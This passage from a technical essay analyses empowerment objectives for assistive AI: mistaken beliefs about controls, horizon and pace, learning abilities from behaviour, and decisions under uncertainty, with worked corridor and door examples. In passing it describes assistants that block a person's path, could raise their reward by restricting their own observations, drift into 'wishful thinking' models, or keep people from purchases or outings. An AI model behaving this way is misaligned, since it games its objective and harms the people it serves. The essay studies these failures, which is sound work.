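A person may also be mistaken about what a reliable interface does. Suppose a technician has swapped the wiring of an adjustable bed's two buttons, so that "up" lowers the bed. The user still has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as with correct wiring, because capacity depends on the best possible use of the buttons. Effective empowerment can also be 1 bit, since each press still determines what the bed does. But the bed moves the wrong way every time until the user discovers the mistake.

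An assistant that maximised either measure would therefore have no reason to fix the wiring or explain it to the user, although both would help immediately. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure would reflect the problem only if the assistant's model of the user included the mistaken belief.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer how people think controls work. Their method assumes that people act sensibly given those beliefs. It uses people's actions on tasks with known goals to estimate the version of the physics in which those actions would have made the most sense. When a person then gives a command, the software predicts the result they expect and chooses the real action whose result comes closest.

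Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, playing 45 games with the help and 45 without. They had been flying as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With the help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose less, from 4.83 to 5.50, and that change was not statistically significant. The players apparently noticed a difference between the game responding to a command and the command having the effect they intended.

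The help also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier regardless of what the players believed. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of correcting for their beliefs.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to infer when they vary with the situation. In a simulation, Reddy, Dragan and Levine gave one artificial user the same wrong idea of the controls everywhere and another user different wrong ideas in different places. Their method learned the first user's beliefs much more easily. Mode switching can cause errors that vary, because a person who forgets the current mode is wrong about what the joystick does only until the next switch. The daily JACO users told Herlant and colleagues that remembering the mode took a lot of concentration, and the manufacturer's staff agreed that forgetting it could be "a real nightmare".

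Showing people what the controls currently do can help. Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2023), in *In Time and Space*, studied robot arms that suggest a new set of joystick movements as the task progresses. Earlier versions reduced mode switches but did not significantly reduce the effort users reported. When users could compare the current and suggested movements before switching, they finished faster, switched less often and reported less effort than with standard mode switching. Such a display doesn't raise capacity, because the formula already assumes the person knows which mode the joystick is in.

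## How far ahead to look, and at whose pace

A person who understands their controls perfectly may still need more time than the assistant allows. The choice of horizon involves an assumption about the person's body, because the horizon is counted in time steps of the assistant's simulation, and how far a person gets in six steps depends on how fast they move.

### A door in a corridor

Suppose a person stands at the end of a corridor, in cell 0. Just beyond cell 2 is a closed door that the assistant can open, with six more cells behind it. Only the cell where the person ends up counts as an outcome.

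If the person moves one cell per step and the horizon is 6, they can reach three cells with the door closed and seven with it open, so opening the door raises their empowerment from 1.58 bits to 2.81. Someone who needs three steps per cell can get no further than cell 2 at this horizon, so opening the door doesn't raise their empowerment. At a horizon of 12, the open door lets them reach five cells instead of three, a gain of 0.74 bits.

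| Horizon | Gain from the door at one step per cell | Gain at three steps per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.22 bits | 0 bits |
| 9 | 1.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 12 | 1.58 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 18 | 1.58 bits | 1.22 bits |
| 24 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

An assistant that looks six steps ahead and wrongly assumes the fast pace would count four cells as reachable that the slow walker can't reach in that time. It would still open the door, which the slow walker needs. If the designer then corrected the pace but left the horizon at 6, the estimate would be exactly right, but the assistant would have no reason to open the door. The pace is part of the action-effect model and the horizon is a separate setting, so correcting only one can make the help worse.

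Suppose the assistant has time either to open the door or to clear an alcove beside cell 0, which adds one cell. At a horizon of 6, the alcove adds 0.42 bits to either walker's empowerment. An assistant that knows both paces opens the door for the fast walker and clears the alcove for the slow one, who gets one extra cell instead of six.

When an assistant serves several people, a short horizon also favours the fast ones. If the two walkers live in identical corridors and the assistant can open only one door, it will open the fast walker's. Giving extra weight to the slow walker's gain wouldn't change this, because that gain is zero.

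The lander experiment of Du and colleagues contains a similar mismatch. The simulated pilot that usually repeats its last command makes a new choice on only 15% of steps, but the bonus is computed from flights with a new choice at every step, as a much quicker pilot could make. The bonus helped every simulated pilot except this one. The difference was small, though, and the bonus didn't match the other pilots' abilities either, so the result only weakly suggests that pace matters.

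### A helper that opens a door or blocks a hallway

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon directly in two small grids. A "leader" represents the person, and a helper tries to increase the leader's choice. Choice here means the variety of states the leader may reach under its present behaviour. Both can move one cell in any of four directions or stay still, and they can't share a cell. The leader's goal is to get an apple, but the helper has no information about that goal.

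In the door scenario, a door separates the leader from the apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch on the far side. In the dead-end scenario, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow hallway. The leader needs no help, but the helper can get in the way by standing at the entrance.

The leader first learned to reach the apple while the helper moved at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues then fixed the leader's behaviour and trained the helper. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, and 12 steps is as good as an unlimited horizon in grids this small. They also tried discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, which set how much weight the helper gives to the choice the leader will have later. The choice the leader will have five steps from now counts for 0.001% of its present value at a discount factor of 0.1, and 17% at 0.7.

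With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the helper went to the switch and stayed there, and the leader got the apple. With short horizons and the lower factor, the helper didn't coordinate with the leader, and the leader failed. Franzmeyer and colleagues explain that a helper with a short horizon doesn't expect the open door to increase the leader's choice. The same thing happens with the slow walker in the corridor.

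In the dead-end scenario, a helper with a short horizon and the high discount factor stood at the entrance to the hallway and kept the leader away from the apple. Someone in a narrow hallway can only go forward, go back or stay, while someone on open floor has five options, so a one-step estimate of empowerment is lower in the hallway. The high discount factor then gives the leader's later empowerment enough weight for the helper to prevent the visit. With a long horizon and the same discount factor, the helper moved to a distant cell and left the way clear.

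Each setting gave the same outcome in all 10 runs. The outcome also didn't depend on whether the helper counted the leader's reachable states or took their entropy, or on whether the two agents learned one after the other or together. As a check, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper that received a reward whenever the leader got the apple, and its leader always succeeded.

They also ran *AvE*, the method of Du and colleagues, on both grids, at every horizon from 1 to 12.

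| Horizon | Does the *AvE* helper open the door? | Does it leave the hallway clear? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 to 12 | No | No |

Only a horizon of 2 gave the right behaviour in both grids. The code that Du and colleagues published uses a horizon of 10, which failed in both.

The horizon probably isn't the whole reason for these erratic results. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the quantity *AvE* computes in practice mixes the helper's empowerment with the leader's. Each grid state includes both agents' positions, so a helper that seeks varied future states also gets credit for its own freedom of movement. Their method removes the helper's share by measuring the variety that remains once the helper's actions are known. It succeeded in both grids with a long horizon, so a long horizon alone can't explain why *AvE* failed. They didn't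 rerun *AvE* without the helper's share to test this explanation.

The leader and the helper moved at the same speed, so these experiments show the effect of a poorly chosen horizon when the assumed pace is right. If the leader had needed three steps to move one cell, a horizon of 3 would have covered only one move, as a horizon of 1 did in the experiments. The helper might then have blocked the hallway at horizons that were safe in the experiments.

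### What goes wrong with a long horizon

At a horizon of 24 or more, both walkers in the corridor gain the same 1.58 bits from the door. This may be a reason to look further ahead, but long horizons cause other errors.

One effect of looking too far ahead is that differences between situations vanish, as they do in the maze once the agent looks far enough ahead to reach every cell from any starting point. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after all-powerful beings who see no structure in the world worth acting on.

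An assistant in this position stops valuing shortcuts. Suppose a back route 40 cells long also leads to the rooms behind the corridor door, and only the nine corridor cells count as outcomes. At a horizon of 60, the fast walker can reach all nine cells with the door open or closed, so opening it adds nothing. The slow walker covers only 20 cells and can't complete the detour, so opening the door adds the full 1.58 bits for them. An assistant that assumed the fast pace would wrongly leave the door shut, though at a horizon of 6 the same assumption happened to lead to the right choice.

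Errors in the action-effect model also have more time to build up over a longer horizon. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it is right about the final state 89% of the time after 6 steps, 70% after 18 and 30% after 60. A model can also be accurate over short distances and wrong over long ones because people get tired. Suppose the slow walker does take three steps per cell, but has to rest for a long time after four cells. The door is then worth 0.74 bits to them at a horizon of 24, while a model that assumes they can keep going gives 1.58.

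Looking further ahead also takes more computation, which mainly affects estimates for slow people. In the corridor, a person can go forward, go back or stay, which makes 729 possible sequences over six steps. The slow walker needs 18 steps to cover the same distance, and so has about 387 million possible sequences. A designer with limited computation might therefore choose a horizon that suits only fast people.

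Long horizons can also make an ordinary purchase look like a loss. Suppose someone has saved up to buy one of four paintings, and delivery takes a week. If the horizon is shorter than a week, the savings add nothing to the person's estimated empowerment, so losing them wouldn't lower it. With a longer horizon, the person can end up with any of the four paintings or keep the money, so their empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. Ordering a painting reduces this to zero. An assistant that tried to preserve the person's empowerment would discourage every purchase, including the one they were saving for.

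The effect is different for something that comes back, such as energy. Suppose a person with a chronic illness can manage one outing, to the shop, the library or a friend's house, and then has to recover at home. Before the outing they have four options, including staying in, which is 2 bits of empowerment. If they recover overnight, an assistant that looks a day ahead calculates no loss from their going out. If they need three days, the same assistant calculates a loss of 2 bits and has a reason to keep them at home. A longer horizon would solve the problem in this case, and how much longer depends on how fast the person recovers.

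### The trouble with any fixed cut-off

Salge and Polani think the horizon, their central free parameter, critically limits where an assistant can use empowerment. A robot that maximises human empowerment might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would have to look much further ahead to allow for things that restrict people now and benefit them later. They compare such things to environmental laws, which limit what people may do today to prevent long-term damage. They therefore consider the method best suited to keeping a robot from obstructing people in the short term. The formula allows longer horizons, but they expect these to require methods that work on several time scales.

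Researchers often set the horizon by trial. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* reports an informal search, in each experiment, for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. According to the paper, the horizon, the length of a simulation step and the amount of noise depend on one another, so a designer has to choose them together for each application. Tuning by trial is reasonable for an agent balancing a pendulum, because the pendulum doesn't change from day to day. If a designer tuned an assistant this way with able-bodied testers, the horizon would suit the testers' pace.

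Choosing a single horizon has a more general problem. A short horizon makes the assistant short-sighted, a long one makes it hoard, as it did with the savings, and any value in between causes odd behaviour around the cut-off. For the slow walker at cell 0, the door is worth nothing at a horizon of 8 and 0.42 bits at a horizon of 9. An assistant with a horizon of 8 would open the door if the person first walked to cell 1, since cell 3 would then be six steps away, but the person has little reason to walk towards a door that is always shut. A horizon that adapts to the situation might avoid this, but the designer would need a rule for adapting it.

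A designer could use empowerment only for people's long-term wants and predict their immediate wishes separately. That would let the person buy a painting. But the designer would then have to infer what the person wants, which these methods are meant to avoid, and would still have to decide where the long term begins.

### Testing the alternatives in the corridor

Discounting replaces the cut-off with a gradual decline. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure multiplies the value of a goal by a factor γ_h, between 0 and 1, for each step the person needs to attain it. A smaller γ_h gives more weight to goals the person can attain soon. A separate factor, γ_r, sets how much weight the robot gives to the person's power at later moments, much like the discount factor in the experiments with the door and the dead end.

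We can apply this to the corridor by treating each cell as a possible goal and assuming the person walks straight to it. With γ_h at 0.9 and capabilities squared as Heitzig and Potham suggest, the door is worth 0.86 bits to the fast walker and the alcove 0.41. For the slow walker, the door is worth 0.23 bits and the alcove 0.37, so the assistant again clears the alcove. The door's value no longer drops to zero, which is an improvement, but γ_h applies to each of the assistant's steps, so it still contains an assumption about pace.

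Heitzig and Potham require that discounting every goal equally leave the ranking of a person's situations unchanged. This covers a wait that postpones every goal by the same amount, but not slow walking, which postpones distant goals more than near ones.

Another option is to combine several horizons. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define discounted empowerment as

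E_λ(s) = Σ λ^k E_(k+1)(s), for k = 0, 1, …, H

where E_(k+1) is the empowerment over k + 1 steps, λ is a discount factor and H is the length of a training episode. They used it to give an agent a useful starting behaviour before it learned to reach particular places in a grid. In their grid a 32-step horizon gave nearly the same value everywhere, and agents trained with a horizon that was too short or too long later learned more slowly. With the sum, the results depended little on λ, so they set it to 0.95 throughout. This is encouraging, but the experiments concern an agent's own empowerment and a body whose pace the simulation knows exactly.

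Long horizons at which everything is reachable don't affect the sum's comparison of options, because they add the same amount to each one. The sum works less well for a slow person if λ is too low. The table shows the value of the door and the alcove under each method, with no upper limit on the horizons in the sum. The values are weighted totals, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Fast walker: door / alcove | Slow walker: door / alcove |
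|---|---|---|
| Single horizon of 6 | 1.22 / 0.42 | 0 / 0.42 |
| Goal-based measure, γ_h = 0.9 | 0.86 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.37 |
| Sum over horizons, λ = 0.8 | 3.5 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 1.6 |
| Sum over horizons, λ = 0.95 | 25.9 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 7.9 |
| Time to walk six cells at the person's own pace | 1.22 / 0.42 | 1.22 / 0.42 |

With λ at 0.95 the assistant opens the door for both people, but at 0.8 it does so only for the fast walker. Adding horizons helps only if some are long enough for the slow walker and are weighted heavily enough. If the sum stopped at 8 steps, the door would be worth nothing to the slow walker whatever the value of λ.

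Soft-horizon empowerment also avoids relying on a single cut-off. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv developed it in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* for an artificial player of games such as Sokoban and Pac-Man. The player groups action sequences into strategies by how much their possible future states overlap, and predicts how useful those states will be later. For a person, the groups and predictions would still depend on how far that person can get.

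The last row of the table measures the horizon in the person's own time. The slow walker gets 18 steps and the fast walker gets 6, so the two estimates become identical. Adjusting the discount factor can have the same effect. If the factor per step is 0.8 for the fast walker, using its cube root, about 0.93, for the slow walker gives exactly the same ranking of options. The same correction works for γ_h in the goal-based measure.

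*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* describes a technique that would make this practical, although the paper uses it only to look further ahead with a reasonable amount of computation. The agent holds each action for several simulation steps before choosing another. If each of the slow walker's simulated actions lasts three steps, 729 sequences are again enough to cover six cells.

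Measuring time in the person's moves can go wrong when the rest of the world doesn't slow down with them. Suppose the corridor door closes automatically six steps after the assistant opens it. The slow walker needs nine steps to get through, so opening it doesn't help them, however far ahead the assistant looks. An assistant that simulates 18 ordinary steps, with the door closing after the sixth, will predict this correctly. But if the designer treats each of the slow walker's moves as one step, the simulated door stays open for six moves, or 18 real steps. The estimate then counts four cells behind the door that the person can't reach. The designer should therefore extend the horizon and leave the timing of doors, lifts and traffic lights unchanged.

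Even one person may not do everything at the same pace. Someone who walks at a third of the usual speed may talk and type as fast as anyone. If the assistant made each of their simulated actions last three steps, it would underestimate what they can do by telephone. The action-effect model therefore needs a separate duration for each kind of action, and the horizon has to be long enough for the slowest one that matters. The differences between the faster actions may have vanished by then, which is a reason to combine a long horizon with shorter ones.

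## Learning a person's abilities from what they do

Timing every kind of action for every person would take a lot of work. A designer might prefer an assistant that learns by watching, so that nobody has to list the actions each person can take. Three methods partly do this, but each still assumes something about what the person can do.

### Watching where a person goes

Franzmeyer and colleagues designed their choice measures for an assistant that has no list of the person's actions and no simulator to run them in. Discrete choice counts the states the person could be in at the end of the time horizon if they keep behaving as they do now, and entropic choice is the entropy of the distribution over those states.

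An assistant can estimate both from a table with a row and a column for every state. Each entry is the fraction of the person's steps from the row's state that led to the column's state. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and further multiplications give them for more steps.

For example, a person in the hall might go to the kitchen 60% of the time and to the bedroom 40%. From the kitchen they go to the garden half the time and stay put the other half, and from the bedroom they always return to the hall. Two steps from now they will be in the garden with probability 0.3, the kitchen with probability 0.3 or the hall with probability 0.4. Their discrete choice is 3 and their entropic choice is 1.57 bits. The assistant can work this out even if it has never seen them walk from the hall to the garden in one trip.

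That shortcut can reintroduce options the person cannot use. Someone may be able to walk from the hall to the kitchen and, after a rest, from the kitchen to the garden, but not do both in a row. In the table, the next move depends only on the present state, so the garden counts as reachable in two steps unless the states also include how tired the person is.

The assistant's position affects where the person can go, so the assistant keeps a separate table for each of its positions and assumes it will stay where it is until the horizon. This works for a robot that holds one door open by standing on a switch. But a robot that could walk ahead and open three doors in turn would get credit only for the door it was standing at.

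Without a record of actions, the assistant also can't tell who caused a move, so it credits a person with the ability to reach every room that a carer chooses to wheel them to. Yang and colleagues similarly point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a place can remain accessible entirely because of other agents, while the person's own actions lose their influence.

The evidence that an assistant can learn to estimate choice from observation comes from the small grids with the door and the dead end, where the helper built its table from what it saw. In two larger tests, a foraging game and a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the leader's choice directly from the leader's decision rule, to keep estimation errors from affecting the results. The helpers did well in both games, which supports choice as an objective, but an assistant watching a real person has no access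 to such a rule. It would have to train a model to predict the person's actions, as Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest.

### Recording what the person does as well

Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, keep the person's actions in the calculation but use only the actions the person takes. Their objective is

Effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γ^t I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

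Here a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the state at that time, and s⁺ is a later state. The method picks s⁺ a random number of steps after s_t, and each additional step multiplies the probability by γ. It has no fixed cut-off, but γ involves the same assumption about pace as other discount factors.

The method never calculates these probabilities directly. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't:

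1. The assistant and the person act together. The assistant records each state, both of their actions, and a state from later in the same session.
2. One network turns the state and both actions into a list of numbers. A second does the same with the state and the assistant's action only, leaving out the person's. A third turns the later state into a list of the same length.
3. Multiplying two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score. Training raises the score when a moment and a later state come from the same session, and lowers it when the later state comes from elsewhere in the batch.
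4. After enough training, the first network's score shows how much the state and both actions raise the probability of the later state, on a logarithmic scale. The second network's score shows the same without the person's action. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the contribution of the person's action, plus a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.
5. The assistant receives this difference as a reward, adjusts its behaviour by reinforcement learning, and returns to the first step.

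Suppose a person leaves a hall by either of two doors equally often, and one leads to the kitchen. The probability that they are later in the kitchen is 0.5 before the assistant observes which door they pushed, and 1 after it observes them push the kitchen door. The difference in log probability is log2(1/0.5), or 1 bit.

The designer still decides which kinds of action to distinguish, because the networks have a separate input for each kind. Listing an impossible action does no harm, because an action the person never takes adds nothing to the estimate. If the person tries to climb the stairs and fails, the data will include an attempt that left them at the bottom, which is the outcome the action-effect model should contain.

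Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that effective empowerment, the information people's actions carry under their actual behaviour, can't exceed their capacity. An accurate estimate of it therefore won't overstate what a person can do, which was the error that sent a robot to clear the stairs for a wheelchair user. The estimate can still understate what a person can do, and an assistant that relies on it can then take away an ability without registering a loss.

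Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, where a program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person. The scores are the rewards earned in three kitchens, and the last column gives the scores for a helper that acts at random.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
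| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random helper is the fairest baseline because the imitated player does much of the cooking alone. Effective empowerment outscored the random helper in all three kitchens, by 22 points in Cramped Room and about 13 in Asymmetric Advantages. *AvE* did worse than random in all three, though only slightly in Coordination Ring.

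The experiment didn't vary which actions *AvE* assumed the person could take, so it doesn't show that a wrong assumption caused *AvE*'s low scores. Myers and colleagues attribute the scores to *AvE*'s method of simulating random futures and measuring their spread, which works in small worlds but breaks down in complicated ones. Their results on the grid of heavy blocks fit this explanation. With two blocks, both methods eventually did about equally well, and *AvE* learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, *AvE* did worse than a random helper.

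In one moment from Coordination Ring, the simulated person put an onion in an empty pot, and the assistant added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Filling that one first might have produced a meal sooner. Myers and colleagues interpret this as the assistant following the person's lead to increase the effect of the person's actions, which is what the objective rewards.

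The paper states several limits. The assistant has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult in practice. This matters especially for people with weak or restricted movement, because a camera may record a failed attempt to lift an arm as no action. The method also assumes that the person and the assistant share the same state. If the assistant could restrict its own observations, it might raise its reward without helping. The assistant learns by trial and error while working with the person, although Ellis and colleagues later avoided this for software assistants by training on existing text. All the people in the study were simulated, and real people may behave differently.

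Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want. If the horizon is long enough,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the reward a person can expect on average over all the goals they might have, β is how reliably they choose good actions, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees that people do reasonably well on average, but low effective empowerment doesn't show that they do badly.

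The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states, and that every state is reachable given enough time. The first assumption fails for someone who wants the same thing every day, and the second fails for a wheelchair user in a house without a lift, who can't get upstairs however long they have.

### Estimating which goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham replace the question of how much a person's actions influence the world with the question of which goals the person would attain if they tried. A goal is a set of states in which something the person might want is true, such as being in the kitchen. Their measure has two parts. The first is the person's capability to attain goal g from state s:

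C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s

C(s, g) = γ_h × the expected value of C(s′, g) otherwise

Here s′ is the next state, and γ_h is the discount factor for delay. If the process ends without the goal being true, the capability is zero. The second part, individual power, combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which is what makes the measure favour reliability.

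Suppose a person is in the living room, and their possible goals are to be there, in the kitchen, in the bedroom or in an upstairs study. Let γ_h be 0.9 and ζ be 2. The kitchen is two steps away, which gives a capability of 0.81, and the bedroom is five steps away, which gives 0.59. If the person can't climb stairs, their capability for the study is zero, and their power is log2(1 + 0.81² + 0.59²), or 1.00 bits. An assistant that expects them to reach the study in four steps calculates 1.28 bits.

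The method still needs a description of the person's actions and their effects, and a model of what the person would do to pursue each goal. The wrong assumption can enter through either. In an earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham say they aim to measure how many goals people can freely choose to reach, given their information, cognitive capabilities and other people's behaviour. That description doesn't mention the body, so a designer could model a person's reasoning carefully and still be wrong about what the person can physically do.

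Heitzig and Potham expect general data about human goals, such as the data behind large language models, to supply the list of possible goals. This is plausible, since most people might want to be upstairs at some time. But general data is much less useful for working out whether a particular person can get upstairs.

The behaviour model has a large effect on what the robot does, as the reasoning behind the best menu size of about six options shows. If the robot offers k options, each for a different goal, the model assumes that the person picks the right one with probability

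p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

so a higher β means fewer mistakes, and a longer menu means more. Each of the k goals has capability p, if we ignore delay, which gives a power of log2(k × p^ζ). Adding options raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

When β and ζ are both 2, k is 6.39. Of the whole numbers on either side, six options are slightly better than seven.

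| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

A person with 20 options has hardly more power, by this measure, than a person with two.

The recommended number of options depends heavily on β. A robot that wrongly assumed a β of 3 would offer 19 options to a person whose β is 2, leaving them with 0.69 bits instead of 1.09. Heitzig and Potham intend the behaviour model to cover physical slips as well as errors of judgement, but this version spreads mistakes evenly over all the wrong options. A single value of β therefore can't represent a person with an unsteady hand, whose slips mostly land on options next to the intended one.

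Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot's model could become convenient but inaccurate, which they call "wishful thinking", because of how it is trained, how detailed it is or which possible goals are chosen. They are particularly concerned about the model of human behaviour. If the training that improves the robot's score also shapes its model of the person, the robot may come to model the person as able to use whatever it provides. They call for independent testing of the whole approach, and their paper offers proofs and worked examples rather than experiments.

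### Two doors and one habit

Estimates based on behaviour miss abilities that a person doesn't use, as they did for the person who always went to the kitchen. Suppose a person has to leave a hall through either the left door, to the kitchen, or the right door, to the bedroom. The table compares four people, assuming for goal-based power that the behaviour model is right, ζ is 2, delay doesn't matter, and the two rooms are the only goals.

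| Person leaving the hall | Capacity | Entropic choice | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each door half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Can use both doors but always takes the left | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Can open only the left door | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Leaves by a random door, pushed by a carer | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |

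The person with the habit and the person who can open only one door behave identically, so entropic choice and effective empowerment give them the same scores. More records of the same behaviour wouldn't distinguish them. A weaker habit causes a smaller error. For example, someone who takes the left door nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits.

The score in the last row is negative because of the choice of ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because complete control over k outcomes then scores log2 k bits and leaving the same outcomes entirely to chance scores −log2 k bits.

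Behaviour understates a person's capacity more when their goals vary less. In the random environments simulated by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and people who pursued their goals most directly used 0.497 bits of it, or 85%. But the simulation made all five goals equally likely, and a person who always had the same goal would use none of their capacity.

Goal-based power handles the habit correctly only if the model predicts that the person would take the right-hand door when they wanted the bedroom. The records provide no evidence of this, because the person has never gone to the bedroom. One of Heitzig and Potham's example models mixes deliberate choice with habit. If the person went left out of habit half the time even when they wanted the bedroom, their capability for the bedroom would be 0.5 and their power would drop to 0.32 bits.

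### The door that was always locked

A person may also have no record of using a door because it was never open. If the right-hand door has been locked for as long as the assistant has been watching, and the person stopped trying it years ago, the assistant has no evidence that they could use it. Unlocking it appears to add nothing to their choice or their effective empowerment, so the assistant leaves it locked and continues to record nobody going through it.

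The estimate helps produce the behaviour that seems to confirm it. Heitzig and Potham say that models used for decisions can't entirely avoid the general problem of performative predictions, which influence the thing they predict.

The helper in the experiment of Franzmeyer and colleagues did learn to open a door, but its random moves could open the door during training. While the leader was learning its route, these moves would sometimes have put the helper on the switch. During its own training, the helper still made a random move on about one step in ten, so it could see what the leader did when the door was open. If the door had stayed shut throughout, the helper's table would have contained no trips through it, and opening it would have had no estimated value. This follows from how the method works, but the experiment didn't test it.

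Random moves might not be enough with a real person. Someone who believes the door is locked won't push it during the few seconds it happens to be open, so the assistant would record that they chose the left again. Telling the person that the door is open would make the observation more informative.

With goal-based power, the assistant can value the door before anyone has used it. If the model predicts that a person who wanted the bedroom would try the door and succeed, unlocking it raises their power from 0 bits to 1. But the prediction that they'd succeed has to come from a source outside the records, such as a clinical test or knowledge of what most people can do. The designer must then again assume something about the person's body.

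In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, an assistant left a bystander shut in for a different reason. Its objective didn't include the bystander. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant could have moved it but never did, because its user's goal never appeared there. Yang and colleagues could still measure the bystander's loss because their estimate simulated moves from a list. An assistant that used only the trapped bystander's observed behaviour might not have detected any loss.

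### Does it matter if nobody uses an option?

Some unused options are unimportant, and ignoring them can make an assistant better. Myers and colleagues present this as an advantage of effective empowerment, because it should help people reach the states they want rather than every possible state.

The board of irrelevant switches misled a robot that maximised capacity, but a robot that maximised effective empowerment would make the right choice. A person who cares only about the goals never touches the switches, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that the person's actions carry no information when only the switches respond, and 2 bits when the goals respond instead. More generally, a person with N possible goals needs at most log2 N bits to pursue any of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore don't regard unused capacity as a fault in the person's behaviour.

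Emergency exits are a harder case. Suppose an office has a main door and a fire exit, and a robot is looking for somewhere to store boxes. On an ordinary day everybody leaves by the main door, so the fire exit adds nothing to anyone's effective empowerment. If a fire blocks the main door, everybody leaves by the fire exit, which still adds 0 bits because their behaviour is again predictable.

The fire exit's value comes from the choices people go on to make after they escape. Effective empowerment adds up future moments, so in principle it can include this value, but the assistant would have to learn it from records of fires. An assistant that learns by trial and error can't wait for a fire to learn what the exit is worth.

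Capacity is a better measure during the fire. A person with a clear exit can leave or stay, which is 1 bit, while a person with a blocked exit has 0 bits. On an ordinary day, though, both doors lead to the same street, so the exit also counts as redundant under capacity unless the model includes the possibility of a fire. Heitzig and Potham go further by giving extra weight to moments of low power when they combine a person's power over time. This would help protect the exit, but again only if the model includes fires.

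Ignoring unused options is therefore defensible when people have no use for them, but not when people haven't needed them yet. Records of behaviour don't show which case applies, and they are least informative about the options people need most rarely.

Suppose an assistant starts with a 50% belief that a person can open the bedroom door, and that anyone who could open it would use it one in ten times they left the hall. If the door is unlocked and the person leaves the hall 20 times without using it, the belief should fall to 11%. Now suppose the assistant is equally unsure whether the person can get through the fire exit, and that anyone who could would need to do so once in 10,000 departures. After 1,000 departures by the main door, the belief has fallen only to 47.5%, so the assistant has learned little and would learn much more from a single fire drill.

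## Acting when a person's abilities are unknown or changing

An assistant may have to decide where to put the boxes while unsure whether a person can use the fire exit. It could act only on its best guess about what the person can physically do, or it could keep several hypotheses and take each into account when it decides.

### The ramp and the stairs under doubt

Take again the robot that has time to clear either a ramp or a staircase. The ramp gives the owner 2 bits whether or not they can climb. The stairs give 3 bits to an owner who can climb and leave one who can't with 1. If q is the probability that the owner can climb, clearing the stairs is worth on average

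3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q bits

The stairs are therefore the better choice only if q is above 0.5. Acting on the more likely hypothesis would give the same answer here, because a wrong choice loses 1 bit either way. If the stairs led to 14 extra rooms instead of six, they would be worth 1 + 3q bits and would be the better choice whenever q was above 1/3. A robot that acted on the more likely hypothesis would still choose them only when q was above 0.5.

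A worst-case rule judges each choice by its lowest value under any hypothesis. That is 1 bit for the stairs and 2 for the ramp, so the robot always clears the ramp. At q = 0.99, clearing the ramp gives the owner 0.98 fewer bits on average than clearing the stairs. The rule also depends heavily on which hypotheses the designer includes. If the designer includes the hypothesis that the owner can't move at all, every choice has a worst case of 0 bits, and the rule gives the robot no reason to clear anything.

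Heitzig and Potham use a formula that falls between these two rules. It averages 2^(−ρ × bits) rather than the bits themselves, and the robot picks the choice with the lowest average. The parameter ρ sets how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty. They designed the formula for uncertainty about how events will unfold. If we apply it to uncertainty about the owner's body, the robot picks the stairs when q exceeds 1/(1 + 2^(−ρ)), which is 0.67 for ρ = 1 and 0.8 for ρ = 2. As ρ grows, the formula approaches the worst-case rule.

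The robot could also ask the owner first. It would then clear the stairs for an owner who can climb and the ramp for one who can't, which gives an average of 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q bits.

| Probability that the owner can climb | Clear the stairs | Clear the ramp | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 bits | 2 bits | 2.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
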